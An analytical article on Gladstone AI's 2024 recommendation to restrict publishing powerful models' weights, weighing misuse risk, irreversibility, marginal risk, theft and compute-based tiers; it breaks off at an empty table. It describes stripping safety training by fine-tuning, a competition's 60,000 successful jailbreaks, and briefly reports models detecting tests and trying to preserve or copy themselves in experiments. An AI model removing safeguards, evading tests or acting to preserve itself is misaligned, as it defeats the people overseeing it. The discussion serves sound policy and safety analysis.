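# Gladstone AI's Proposal to Outlaw Publishing the Weights of Highly Capable AI Models

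## The report, its authors and the practice it would restrict

*Defense in Depth* is an action plan on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The consultancy Gladstone AI wrote it under a contract with the US State Department and released it on 11 March 2024. Most of the plan concerns export controls, safety research, a licensing agency and international agreements. It also recommends that the authorities consider making it illegal to publish the weights of powerful AI models, with prison as a possible penalty. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. At the time, companies including Meta and Google were already posting the weights of some of their models online for anyone to download, and thousands of developers were building on them.

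### What a person can do with downloaded weights

A language model converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers by multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The stored numbers are the weights, which are learned in training rather than chosen by programmers. During training, the program predicts pieces of existing text, measures how wrong each prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

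Copying a trained model is cheap, so someone who downloads one avoids the large cost of training it. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, Stability AI (2024) cited OpenAI's figure of $100 million for training GPT-4 and estimated that training a new model with 70 billion weights might cost nearly $5 million on rented computers.

Most people use a hosted model and never handle its weights. They type into a website, which sends the text to the developer's servers and returns an answer. The developer can filter what goes in and out, keep records, close an account or withdraw the model. Some developers let customers adjust a hosted model, but only on the developer's machines and under its rules.

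Anyone with a model's weights can run it on a private computer, offline, without the developer knowing. This is a large part of the appeal for a hospital or bank with confidential records, and the smallest models run on a phone. People with the weights can also study how the model arrives at its answers and, more important for the dispute over Gladstone's plan, change it. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training briefly on a small set of chosen examples. Stability AI's filing describes research teams who built on the company's published image model to reconstruct what a patient was seeing from as little as one hour of brain scans. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests, and whoever does this can then publish the altered copy online.

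Stability AI counted the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, up to February 2024. It found that 4,560 outside developers had released 12,132 variants of Meta's Llama models, and that people had downloaded those variants about 11.6 million times. The company calls these totals approximate, and it had a reason to show the ecosystem as large because it earns money partly from open models. Even if the true numbers were much smaller, Meta could no longer recall Llama by deleting its own copy.

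Running a large model after downloading it takes expensive hardware and someone who knows how to set it up. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) points out that a hosted service with ample computing power can make a model available to far more people, whether or not they can access its weights. Publishing the weights mostly changes who controls the model.

### Why "open source" is a loose fit

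The press mostly called the practice "open source", and Gladstone's authors call it "open-access", but "open-weight" is more exact. Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. Other programmers can read the code, find a fault and rebuild the program from scratch.

A model's weights are a file of several billion numbers that people cannot read in any ordinary sense, and developers usually keep the full method of producing them private. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* describes open-weight models as ones whose developers share the weights without the full training code or data. The recipient can therefore run and modify the model but cannot reproduce it. The licences are also often narrower than open-source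 ones. Stability AI forbids a range of unlawful or misleading uses of its most capable models, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites a piece whose title says that Meta's Llama licence "is still not Open Source". These licence limits are legal, and nothing in the file enforces them.

A law against publishing the weights of powerful models would leave Linux and nearly all other open-source software unaffected.

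### Open weights in early 2024

Meta had the most at stake of any developer. It had released the first LLaMA model in stages in 2023 and then Llama 2, and it was preparing Llama 3, which the technology news site The Decoder expected to match GPT-4 (*Banning open source AI models*). Meta had also said that it aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at all economically important work, and then open-source it. Mowshowitz (2024) notes in *On the Gladstone Report*, a long section-by-section commentary on the plan, that Gladstone reminds its readers of this aim.

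Besides Meta, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, named Google, Microsoft, Mistral and several smaller organisations as developers that had published weights, though not always those of their best models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and so is hardly neutral, told the agency that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. If it was right, a rule confined to "powerful" models would soon have affected actual releases.

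The federal government had not decided whether to restrict the publication of model weights when Gladstone delivered its plan to the State Department on 26 February 2024. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden had told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of widely available weights, and to confer with the Secretary of State. NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, appeared on the same day that Gladstone delivered its plan. NTIA received 332 written comments and later advised against restricting the models then available.

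### The commission and the authors

Gladstone AI was a four-person company that gave government employees technical briefings on AI. *Defense in Depth* (2024) has three authors: Edouard Harris, the lead author and the firm's chief technology officer; his brother Jeremie Harris, its chief executive; and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who had run the firm before Jeremie. The brothers had earlier founded an AI start-up that went through the Silicon Valley incubator Y Combinator.

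The fullest account of how the commission came about is TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, by Billy Perrigo, who obtained the plan before its release. The Harrises began briefing officials in 2021. They say officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year they found an interested office in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The bureau wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. This origin probably explains some of the plan's vocabulary, such as its unusual use of "proliferation" for uploading a file. In arms control, the word commonly refers to the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it.

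Sources differ slightly on when the report was commissioned. Gladstone's own announcement, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* gives November. TIME's chronology explains both dates, since the bureau invited bids in October and public records put the commission, a $250,000 contract, in November. The authors say they worked on the report for thirteen months, which fits a start around the turn of the year. The report is 247 pages long by TIME's count, and its executive summary is 13 pages.

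Harris and his co-authors spoke with more than 200 people, including officials of the US, British and Canadian governments, staff of large cloud companies, security and computing specialists, people at AI safety organisations, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI developers. That is a lot of access for a firm of four. But it is harder to tell what the interviews establish, because the plan uses them as testimony and not as a survey. Mowshowitz, who shares most of the authors' worries, complains that on whether developers are ready for a loss of control, the plan quotes three worried insiders out of roughly 200 people and gives no figure for how many others agreed. He writes that a sceptic could fairly assume these were the three most worried.

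Some of the plan's recommendations call for heavy spending on educating officials about AI, which was Gladstone's business. By the time the plan came out, Beall had left the firm to start Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising group that launched the same day and wanted AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris said that the State Department had asked for "a neutral source of expert technical analysis" and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding. These interests do not show that the analysis is wrong, but they are a reason for some caution in calling it neutral.

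The government paid for the plan but did not adopt it. The first page carries a notice that the authors' views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government. In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times (2024) that there were "differing views in the AI community on the nature and urgency of risk". Edouard Harris recalled in 2025 that he had met a good deal of resistance behind the scenes to printing words such as "extinction" and "AGI", but he did not say from whom.

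### The plan and the recommendation

The plan has five "lines of effort". The first is a set of interim measures for the executive branch over one to three years: an observatory to track the field, temporary safeguards for developers, a task force to oversee them, and controls on the supply chain, including chip exports. The second would prepare the government for emergencies through training, warning indicators and contingency plans. The third would fund safety research and technical standards. Under the fourth, Congress would create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and establish civil and criminal liability. The fifth would write the safeguards into international law and create an international agency to verify them. The ban on publishing weights is one of dozens of proposed measures. A more drastic one would have Congress outlaw training models above a certain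 amount of computing power.

The recommendation on weights is known mainly second-hand. TIME reports that it calls on authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, for example under open-source licences, and that violations might carry jail time. Apart from "urgently", the phrasing is largely TIME's paraphrase. As worded there, the recommendation is that the government consider a ban soon, rather than enact one. Later in the article, TIME drops "consider" and refers to "the recommendation to outlaw the open-sourcing of advanced AI model weights", and The Decoder's headline begins with "banning".

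Edouard Harris did not rely on the hedge when he spoke to TIME. He called the proposal "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and said the authors had spent a lot of time looking for ways around such measures. The rest of the plan also leans towards prohibition. Section 0.5.1.6, by Mowshowitz's numbering, presents open release as dangerous and irreversible. Section 4.1.3 sorts models into tiers by training compute and test scores, with stricter duties for higher tiers. Section 4.2.1 would make developers liable if they failed to safeguard their weights, which Mowshowitz reads as in effect a ban on open weights. Section 4.2.2 adds criminal penalties. In its filing to NTIA, Stability AI summarised the scheme as licensing backed by "expedited criminal proceedings" against anyone who develops or distributes the covered models without a licence.

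A system like that hardly needs a separate law against publication. A developer who uploaded a covered model without a licence would commit an offence, and one whose licence required it to keep the weights secure would breach the licence by uploading them. It is less clear at which tier the restriction would start. Mowshowitz writes that open weights are "presumably" not allowed in the third of the four tiers and are allowed in the first, which leaves the second unclear. Edouard Harris has since said that all the numerical thresholds were examples.

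The authors appear to have favoured a ban on publishing the most capable models' weights, put it to the government as something to consider, and left a regulator to define "powerful". This proposal is different from the publication controls in section 4.1.4, which concern research papers and techniques that make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

Harris and colleagues include none of this in the executive summary. They mention open-access models there only once, in a list of challenges, as a case in which the AI supply chain is "especially prone to proliferation". They also warn that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and that specialists need to check them.

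## Why the authors wanted publication of weights restricted

The authors expect that future models could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, or could escape human control. Anyone with such a model's weights could cheaply remove its safeguards. Once the developer had published the weights, it could not take them back. Its tests could not show how other people would later modify the model, and it might not be liable for the harm they did with it. The authors conclude that the government can have a say over such a model only before its release.

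The authors make this argument in sections 0.5.1.6, 0.5.4.1 and 5.5.1 of the plan, which Mowshowitz's commentary summarises, and Edouard Harris added to it in interviews with TIME and VentureBeat. The parts of the argument depend on one another. A developer's inability to recall a model matters only if the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would be much less worrying if its safeguards held.

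### Could a published model do that much harm?

Harris and colleagues sort the dangers into weaponization, meaning the use of AI in catastrophic attacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human efforts to contain it. They say that the spread of AI capabilities "serves to amplify both risks". According to VentureBeat, their examples of weaponization include systems that find unknown software flaws on their own and systems that help design biological weapons. Their claim was about later models, and they did not say that any model of early 2024 could carry out such an attack from start to finish.

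Sceptics in 2024 had decent evidence for their side. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites exercises on biological weapons in which teams with a language model performed about as well as teams without one. On hacking, CSIS found that experts disagreed, because a tool that finds software flaws also helps the people who fix them.

The biological evidence is now outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models for the British government. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. In 2023 models could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that usually require ten years or more. *The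 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that new models have abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

A high test score does not prove that a model would enable an attack. Someone with perfect laboratory advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and finding many new software flaws improves security if the people who find them patch them. But critics can no longer argue that the models are no help to attackers.

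Closed models hold most of the best scores, so the proposal's relevance depends on how far downloadable models trail them. Estimates of that lag vary with what people measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about a year on an index that combines 39 benchmarks, while Bengio and colleagues give three to twelve months depending on the capability. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

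The gap between open and closed models may be larger on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a new open-weight model. One test measured how far a model got towards exploiting each of 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. Even so, on most measures, a capability that first appears in a closed model turns up in a downloadable one within about a year. The authors' worry about future models was reasonable on that score, and those models were not far off.

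Their claim about loss of control has less support. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) omit this danger from their list of risks from open release because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, which publishes its own models' weights and so has an interest in the conclusion. The omission is still defensible. Bengio and colleagues report controlled experiments in which models tried to preserve themselves or copy themselves elsewhere, and a model inclined to do that may do it on its developer's own servers. Wider distribution could plausibly mean more careless operators and nobody able to switch off every copy, but this is conjecture, and the case for restricting publication rests mainly on misuse.

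### How well safeguards hold

TIME reports that the ease and low cost of removing safeguards persuaded the authors. Researchers have since tested this part of the argument more than any other, and most of their results support it.

Tse and colleagues review the research and find that a small effort is often enough to undo a published model's safety training. They also warn that tests of these defences can overstate their strength. One much-studied defence, "unlearning", is meant to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model has already acquired. Bengio and colleagues report that the best versions resist only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is very little compared with the original training run. Safeguards also weaken by accident when a developer adapts a model using harmless data. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped government testers with offensive hacking without refusing,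 so they had few safeguards to remove.

The most promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2025 by filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, the model became more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models given safeguards after training. Tse and colleagues add that such filtering has not reduced performance on unrelated tasks. These results, which Gladstone AI could not have known about in March 2024, are the best reason to doubt that safeguards on open models must always be weak.

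However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a model can still provide information that was filtered out of its training data if it can search the web. A model ignorant of biology might search as clumsily as a person who is, but nobody seems to have checked this in large models, and there is no defence yet that survives tampering. Researchers also do not know which capabilities filtering works for. It may well work better for biology than for hacking, since any good programmer knows much of what an attacker knows about software.

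Not everyone has the hardware that the largest models need, so Tse and colleagues place the immediate danger with well-resourced groups. But one such group can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for everyone else. The same framework cites evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability in larger models, which fits the authors' decision to worry about powerful models and leave small ones alone.

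Users can get around the safeguards of closed models too. Bengio and colleagues note that a large competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. Gladstone AI concedes in section 0.5.1.7 of its plan that nobody knows how to stop users from persuading a hosted model to ignore its safeguards. But a company that hosts its model keeps its controls in place and can fix a weakness for every user at once, and companies' work on this has made attacks take far more effort. In 2024 it was unclear how much these advantages mattered. NTIA's *Public Safety* says only that closed models' protections "might end up providing significant additional protection". Later evidence suggests that they do, at least against people without much time or skill.

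### No recall

Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that if someone turns a published model into a weapon, "you can't take it back — you just take the damage". Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from Thinking Machines, a company in favour of open models, accepts it. Tse and colleagues base their framework partly on the fact that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. If the developer of an open model issues a corrected version, people using the old one have to choose to install it, and a malicious user won't.

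When a choice is irreversible, there is normally a reason to wait, since waiting keeps both options open. But waiting can also cause permanent losses, such as a year of research that did not happen. The danger of publishing a given model's weights also changes over time. Mowshowitz thought in 2024 that publishing the weights of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, would not have been a major concern and would mostly have stopped mattering within a year, because better models would be available.

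The argument from irreversibility is stronger for some dangers than for others. Once software companies have patched the flaws that an old model can find, that model is of little use for hacking, but working instructions for making a pathogen remain usable even after a newer model writes better ones. So irreversibility should count most where defences improve slowly, and biology looks like the clearest case. Gladstone does not separate these two kinds of danger in its public argument. It therefore understates the case for restricting a model with strong biological skills and overstates the case for restricting one that is only good at code.

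### What tests can show before release

A published model's weights stay the same, but people develop better ways of adapting the model, connect it to new tools and buy faster hardware. This seems to be what Edouard Harris meant when he told TIME that an open model that looks safe "could still be dangerous down the road". Section 0.5.1.6 of the plan makes the related point that a model's good record on its developer's servers is weak evidence about how it will behave once the weights are public. Mowshowitz agrees, but observes that there is better evidence when a clearly stronger model is already open and nothing terrible has happened, in which case the weaker one is probably fine.

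Harris went further when he told VentureBeat that no one knew how to measure how dangerous someone could make an open model. That was roughly true in March 2024. Testers mostly questioned the finished model with its safeguards in place, which shows only the least it can do. Some developers now retrain the model for harm before release and test the result, which gives a better idea of the most it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the altered versions did not reach the company's thresholds for high capability.

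This is an advance, but it covers only part of the problem. A company's testers have limited time and use the methods they know, whereas outsiders have years and can use methods that do not exist yet. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the whole range of models that might be derived from theirs, not just the version they release. They also note that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues say that few developers do worst-case testing and that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

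Harris's position was milder than "outlaw publication" suggests. He told VentureBeat that controls should come early and that researchers should learn to measure the danger, "so we can continue to scale up open-access releases safely and securely". By that reasoning, restrictions are needed until the tests are good enough, and should loosen as the tests improve. The public statements contain no indication of how good the tests would have to be.

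Some release methods fall between banning the publication of weights and publishing them immediately. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model first, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for making staged release the general practice, with a developer's freedom to publish depending on the safety it has demonstrated. These arrangements impose controls before release, as Gladstone's authors want, but still lead to publication for models that pass the safety checks.

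### Control after release

In section 0.5.4.1 of the plan, the authors argue that a malicious person could do harm with an open model and there would be no way to hold its creator liable. Liability matters because a developer that expected to pay for such harm would have a reason to withhold a dangerous model, and the government could perhaps leave the decision to the developer. "No way" is stronger than the evidence supports, since Tse and colleagues describe it as unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Settling the question would not help much in the worst cases, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The authors also doubt that liability would be enough.

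In section 5.5.1, the authors argue that attempts to control how people distribute or use open models after release do not work, so the only way to contain such a model is not to build it or not to make it open. They also measure safety partly by how long a rival would need to train a model as good as the best one from scratch. If the best model's weights were published, a rival could download them in almost no time instead.

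This seems right about determined attackers, but it is too bleak about everyone else. The sites that host models can remove dangerous versions and ask downloaders to identify themselves. Markings in a model's weights can help investigators trace an altered copy to its source, although Tse and colleagues admit that, with some effort, people can defeat both tracing methods they describe. Even basic filters that come with a model will deter the lazy and prevent some accidents.

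Mowshowitz also gives a political reason for acting early. He expects that a government that had let dangerous weights spread would try to police every machine able to run them, which would be far more intrusive than licensing a few large developers. This is a guess about how governments behave, but supporters of open models have some reason to take it seriously, since they would be among those inspected.

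### Marginal risk

The main objection to the proposal concerns marginal risk, which is the harm expected if a developer publishes a model's weights minus the harm expected if it does not. If a model only repeats information that the same person could find with a search engine or an existing model, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answers look frightening.

This reply is aimed at the authors' claim about mass-casualty attacks and is compatible with nearly all their other claims. Even if a model had no working safeguards, could not be recalled and had a creator who was immune from every lawsuit, publishing it might add very little to the risk of such attacks. NTIA relied on this reasoning in July 2024, when it found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions but left open the option of imposing them later.

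The two sides disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. NTIA wanted evidence of added danger before the government restricted anything. Harris and colleagues want "a wide margin of safety" because the risks are severe, uncertain and irreversible, which puts the burden on whoever wants to publish. Neither side had measured the added danger, and there has been little progress since. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still fail to compare open models systematically with what was available before.

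Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that as models grow more powerful, "the scales tip" and the risks of open access outweigh the rewards. In other words, he expected the marginal risk of open access to rise. The new findings on biology and hacking make this more likely than it was in 2024, but they do not establish it, because marginal risk depends on a comparison with closed models, which have also improved.

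How much danger an open model adds depends on how well companies safeguard closed models of the same ability. If a hosted model could help with an attack but reliably refuses, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds a great deal of danger, but it adds little if an unskilled but patient user can get the hosted model to help. Better safeguards on closed models therefore make publishing weights riskier by comparison, which is awkward for supporters of open weights.

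Another weakness of using marginal risk to make decisions is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. If each of ten successive models raised the danger by 10% over the one before, no single step would seem worth opposing, but the danger would end up about 2.6 times what it was at the start. A regulator could avoid this by comparing new models with those available on a fixed date instead of with last month's release. That would be closer to Gladstone's approach, which sets limits in advance.

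Developers already apply a version of this idea. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, including GPT-5, which followed two days later. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay for AI Frontiers, objects that such caution keeps open models permanently behind closed ones because of risks he considers speculative. But a lag also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI has warned that this time is shrinking, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

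### What a restriction would cost

Other critics accept that open weights carry some added risk but argue that restricting them would do more harm. Both sides see benefits in open models. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world", and he told VentureBeat that experimenting with open models had definite benefits for safety and security. His argument for restrictions concerned the most powerful models, and not all of the benefits depend on those.

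Of the benefits of publishing weights, research bears most directly on the authors' case for restricting them. Outsiders need the weights to do some work on making models behave, to check a developer's claims properly, and to find out how a model's safeguards fail. If restrictions slowed the search for durable safeguards and reliable worst-case tests, they would prolong the conditions that the authors cite to justify them. The authors respond that some of the safety research they want the government to fund could use existing open models, and that selected researchers would get secure access to closed ones.

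That answer depends on somebody granting the access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains of a "permissioned frontier", where the best scientists can reach the most advanced models only by joining a handful of secretive companies. He thinks of safety as the correction of errors and wants many more people looking for them. If he is right, a programme of vetted researchers would find fewer errors than a larger group would. But it would still be much better than nothing, and he does not show that only a crowd would catch the most dangerous errors.

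Supporters of open weights dispute the assumption that attackers gain more from them than defenders. A hospital or a ministry can use an open model to look for flaws in its own software and respond to a break-in without depending on a supplier. Tse and colleagues consider this a real strength, but say it lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than the models improve and reach attackers. In software they may well do so, because a patch can go out in days. It is harder to see how a downloadable model would let a country prepare for an engineered disease nearly that quickly.

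CSIS argues that open models could help the Pentagon preserve competition among its suppliers, because large models are so expensive to build and run that the industry tends towards a few big companies. If a military system were built on an open model, the department could hire a different contractor to maintain or retrain it. CSIS compares this with the Army's purchase of a new helicopter, when the Army turned down a cheaper bid that had not met its requirements for open technical data. The analysts call their evidence preliminary and ask for figures on cost, so their argument is a good reason to assess the effect on defence before passing a ban, but hardly a decisive reason to reject one.

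The broadest objection is about power. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they rely on. Openness would not necessarily prevent this. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) observe that it lets start-ups and independent researchers enter the field, but that technology giants can also use it to entrench themselves and rival countries can use it to save years of work and billions of dollars.

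The loss of these benefits would depend on where the government drew the line. A team adapting a model to a language with few speakers, or a clinic with private records, can often use a model well short of the best, and limits on only the most capable models would not affect them. The objection about power is harder to answer because it concerns exactly those models, and the authors' public answers to it are weak. They say "the scales tip" but estimate neither the costs nor the benefits. Mowshowitz regrets that they do not discuss regulatory capture, the tendency of large companies to bend the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Under a licensing scheme, a few companies would hold all the strongest models with the government's approval, and the authors needed to explain why that would be safe.

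### Stolen weights

Keeping weights private protects nobody if the developer cannot guard them. Harris and colleagues warn in their executive summary that inadequate security at the leading companies could let someone steal the most advanced American systems and use them against the United States.

Later work supports the authors' view that weights are hard to protect from theft. A report by RAND, a research organisation with long experience of defence questions, concludes that a thief with the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", and that adequate security would take investment well beyond what companies were on course to make. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The possible thieves range from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state agencies.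 Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the market is unlikely to fix this, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a theft could do, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Section 0.5.4.1 of the plan rests on similar reasoning about companies that publish weights, so by the authors' logic closed developers need watching too.

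Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that there were no reports of anyone stealing a model's weights, and found this strange given how poor the security seemed. He guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt.

Even if models are easy to steal, a ban on publishing their weights would still limit who gets them. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas publication also gives the model to extremist groups, petty criminals and individuals who could never have broken into a well-defended company. A ban would therefore mainly hinder these weaker, more numerous attackers and do very little to stop a capable state. It might even make theft more attractive, since stealing would become the only way to get a model that people could previously download for free.

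If a model were stolen, a ban on publication would keep its weights from the public only until one of the thieves posted them online. The model would then be as public as if its developer had uploaded it, and no one could recall it. Anyone who accepts the authors' reasons for restricting publication therefore has to accept the cost of securing unpublished models, and RAND's work suggests that securing them is harder and more expensive than restricting publication.

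## The compute and test-score thresholds

A law against publishing the weights of powerful models needs a definition of "powerful", preferably one that a developer can apply before spending $100 million on training. Section 4.1.3 of Gladstone's plan gives an example. Its main measure is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and its second is a score on a knowledge test.

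The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. Training a model takes so many FLOP that people write the totals as powers of ten. The number 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as large.

Compute does not measure danger, but a regulator can use it before a model exists, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run from the number of chips and the length of the run, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's records. TIME reports that the authors see high-end chips as a significant bottleneck on AI progress and think that controlling their spread may be the most important requirement for long-term safety. This approach relies on a rough link between compute and ability. A model trained with more compute can do more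 if other factors are equal, but those factors have changed quickly.

### The four tiers

The boundaries in this table come second-hand from Mowshowitz's commentary, which cites a chart in section 4.1.3.4 of the plan. The duties come from his account and TIME's, neither of which gives a complete list.

| Tier | Training compute | Main duties | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 FLOP | None reported | Allowed |
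| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Test the model on MMLU | Unclear |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, or 70% on MMLU | Get permission to train and deploy; keep the weights secure | Presumably unlawful |
| 4 | 10^25 FLOP and above | Do not train, because the risk of losing control is too high | Does not arise |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Only developers of Tier 2 models have to run the test, and a model that reaches 70% moves up to Tier 3.

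TIME describes a lower threshold, above which a company would need the government's permission, and a higher one, above which training would be illegal, but it does not number the tiers. The lower threshold fits Tier 3 best. Publishing weights probably also becomes unlawful at Tier 3, since Gladstone AI calls a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". Deliberately publishing the weights would have the same effect, so it would make little sense to allow that while forbidding leaks. It is unclear whether publishing would also be unlawful at Tier 2, which spans a tenfold range of compute.

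TIME and Mowshowitz differ on where the ban on training would start. According to TIME, the report's example threshold is just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Mowshowitz puts it at 10^25 FLOP and uses an estimate of 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4. By his figures, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and, narrowly, Inflection-2 fall in Tier 4, so the ban would have covered the training of models that were already on sale.

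Mowshowitz's figures are probably the better guide to the chart, because he gives exact numbers and the section they come from. Harris replied that the numbers were only examples, but did not say that Mowshowitz had copied them wrongly. Harris also quoted TIME's sentence with approval, so he apparently saw no contradiction. TIME may have been describing another figure in the plan, 10^26 FLOP for a voluntary pause in training, which is a little above the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini.

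The conflict over where the training ban starts matters less for publication than for training. By Mowshowitz's figures, GPT-4 used 21 times the compute at which Tier 3 begins, so its weights would have to stay private wherever the ban started. But an American company could build such a model only if the ban started above GPT-4's level of compute.

These numbers are strict compared with other proposals. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general models above 10^25. Neither bans anything at those levels. Even ControlAI, a campaign group that wants firm limits on advanced AI, would require training licences only from 10^25 FLOP, the level at which training would be banned altogether in Gladstone's example. Greg Allen of CSIS told TIME that the US government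 used compute thresholds to trigger monitoring and other requirements, and that it was quite unlikely to start using them as limits without some kind of shock.

### The breakout timeline

The numbers in the example come from an "AI breakout timeline", which Harris and colleagues define as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current best. Officials who plan for emergencies would decide how much warning they need, and regulators would set thresholds to provide it. The example is meant to make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

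The basic formula is:

time = training compute / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Performing GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 training operations in 18 months would take about 1,120 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard chip for training large models in early 2024. An H100's top speed is 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use. At 40% utilization it performs about 396 trillion a second, or roughly 1.87×10^22 over 18 months (about 47.3 million seconds). *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, a running set of notes on AI hardware, gives a similar estimate of 10^21 operations per H100 per month at the same utilization, which works out to about 1,170 chips.

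The authors' worst-case assumptions may differ from these, so 1,120 chips is an illustration, but it is a small number. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its large open-weight model of July 2024, on more than 16,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many could match GPT-4's training compute in 38 days. Fewer units of newer hardware would be needed. Nesov counts one of Nvidia's later GB200 systems as five H100s, so about 225 of them would be enough.

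Eighteen months of warning therefore depends on stopping unfriendly actors from collecting even a modest number of chips. TIME says the authors want the government to explore granting export licences only for chips that can report whether they are part of a large training run. The eighteen months also applies only to GPT-4, and the same 1,120 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the bottom of Tier 3, in 26 days.

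Publishing the weights would make the calculation pointless. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and take 1.8 hours to download at one gigabit a second. A group that the government had kept 18 months away from a GPT-4 equivalent could download one that day, although it would still need hardware to run it.

This last step is an inference from the authors' definition of breakout timeline, which doesn't quite fit because it covers only training from scratch. Someone who downloads a model has the same breakout timeline as before, but it no longer constrains them. They can also continue training from the downloaded weights, which saves them most of the work of building something slightly better. A plan to gain time by controlling chips therefore has to address publication, or developers can undo the delay by releasing their weights.

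### Where real models fall

A simple approximation gives the training compute of most language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights then takes about four more per weight.

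The next table applies the formula to four open-weight models, using figures from their developers.

| Model | Published | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute | MMLU | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
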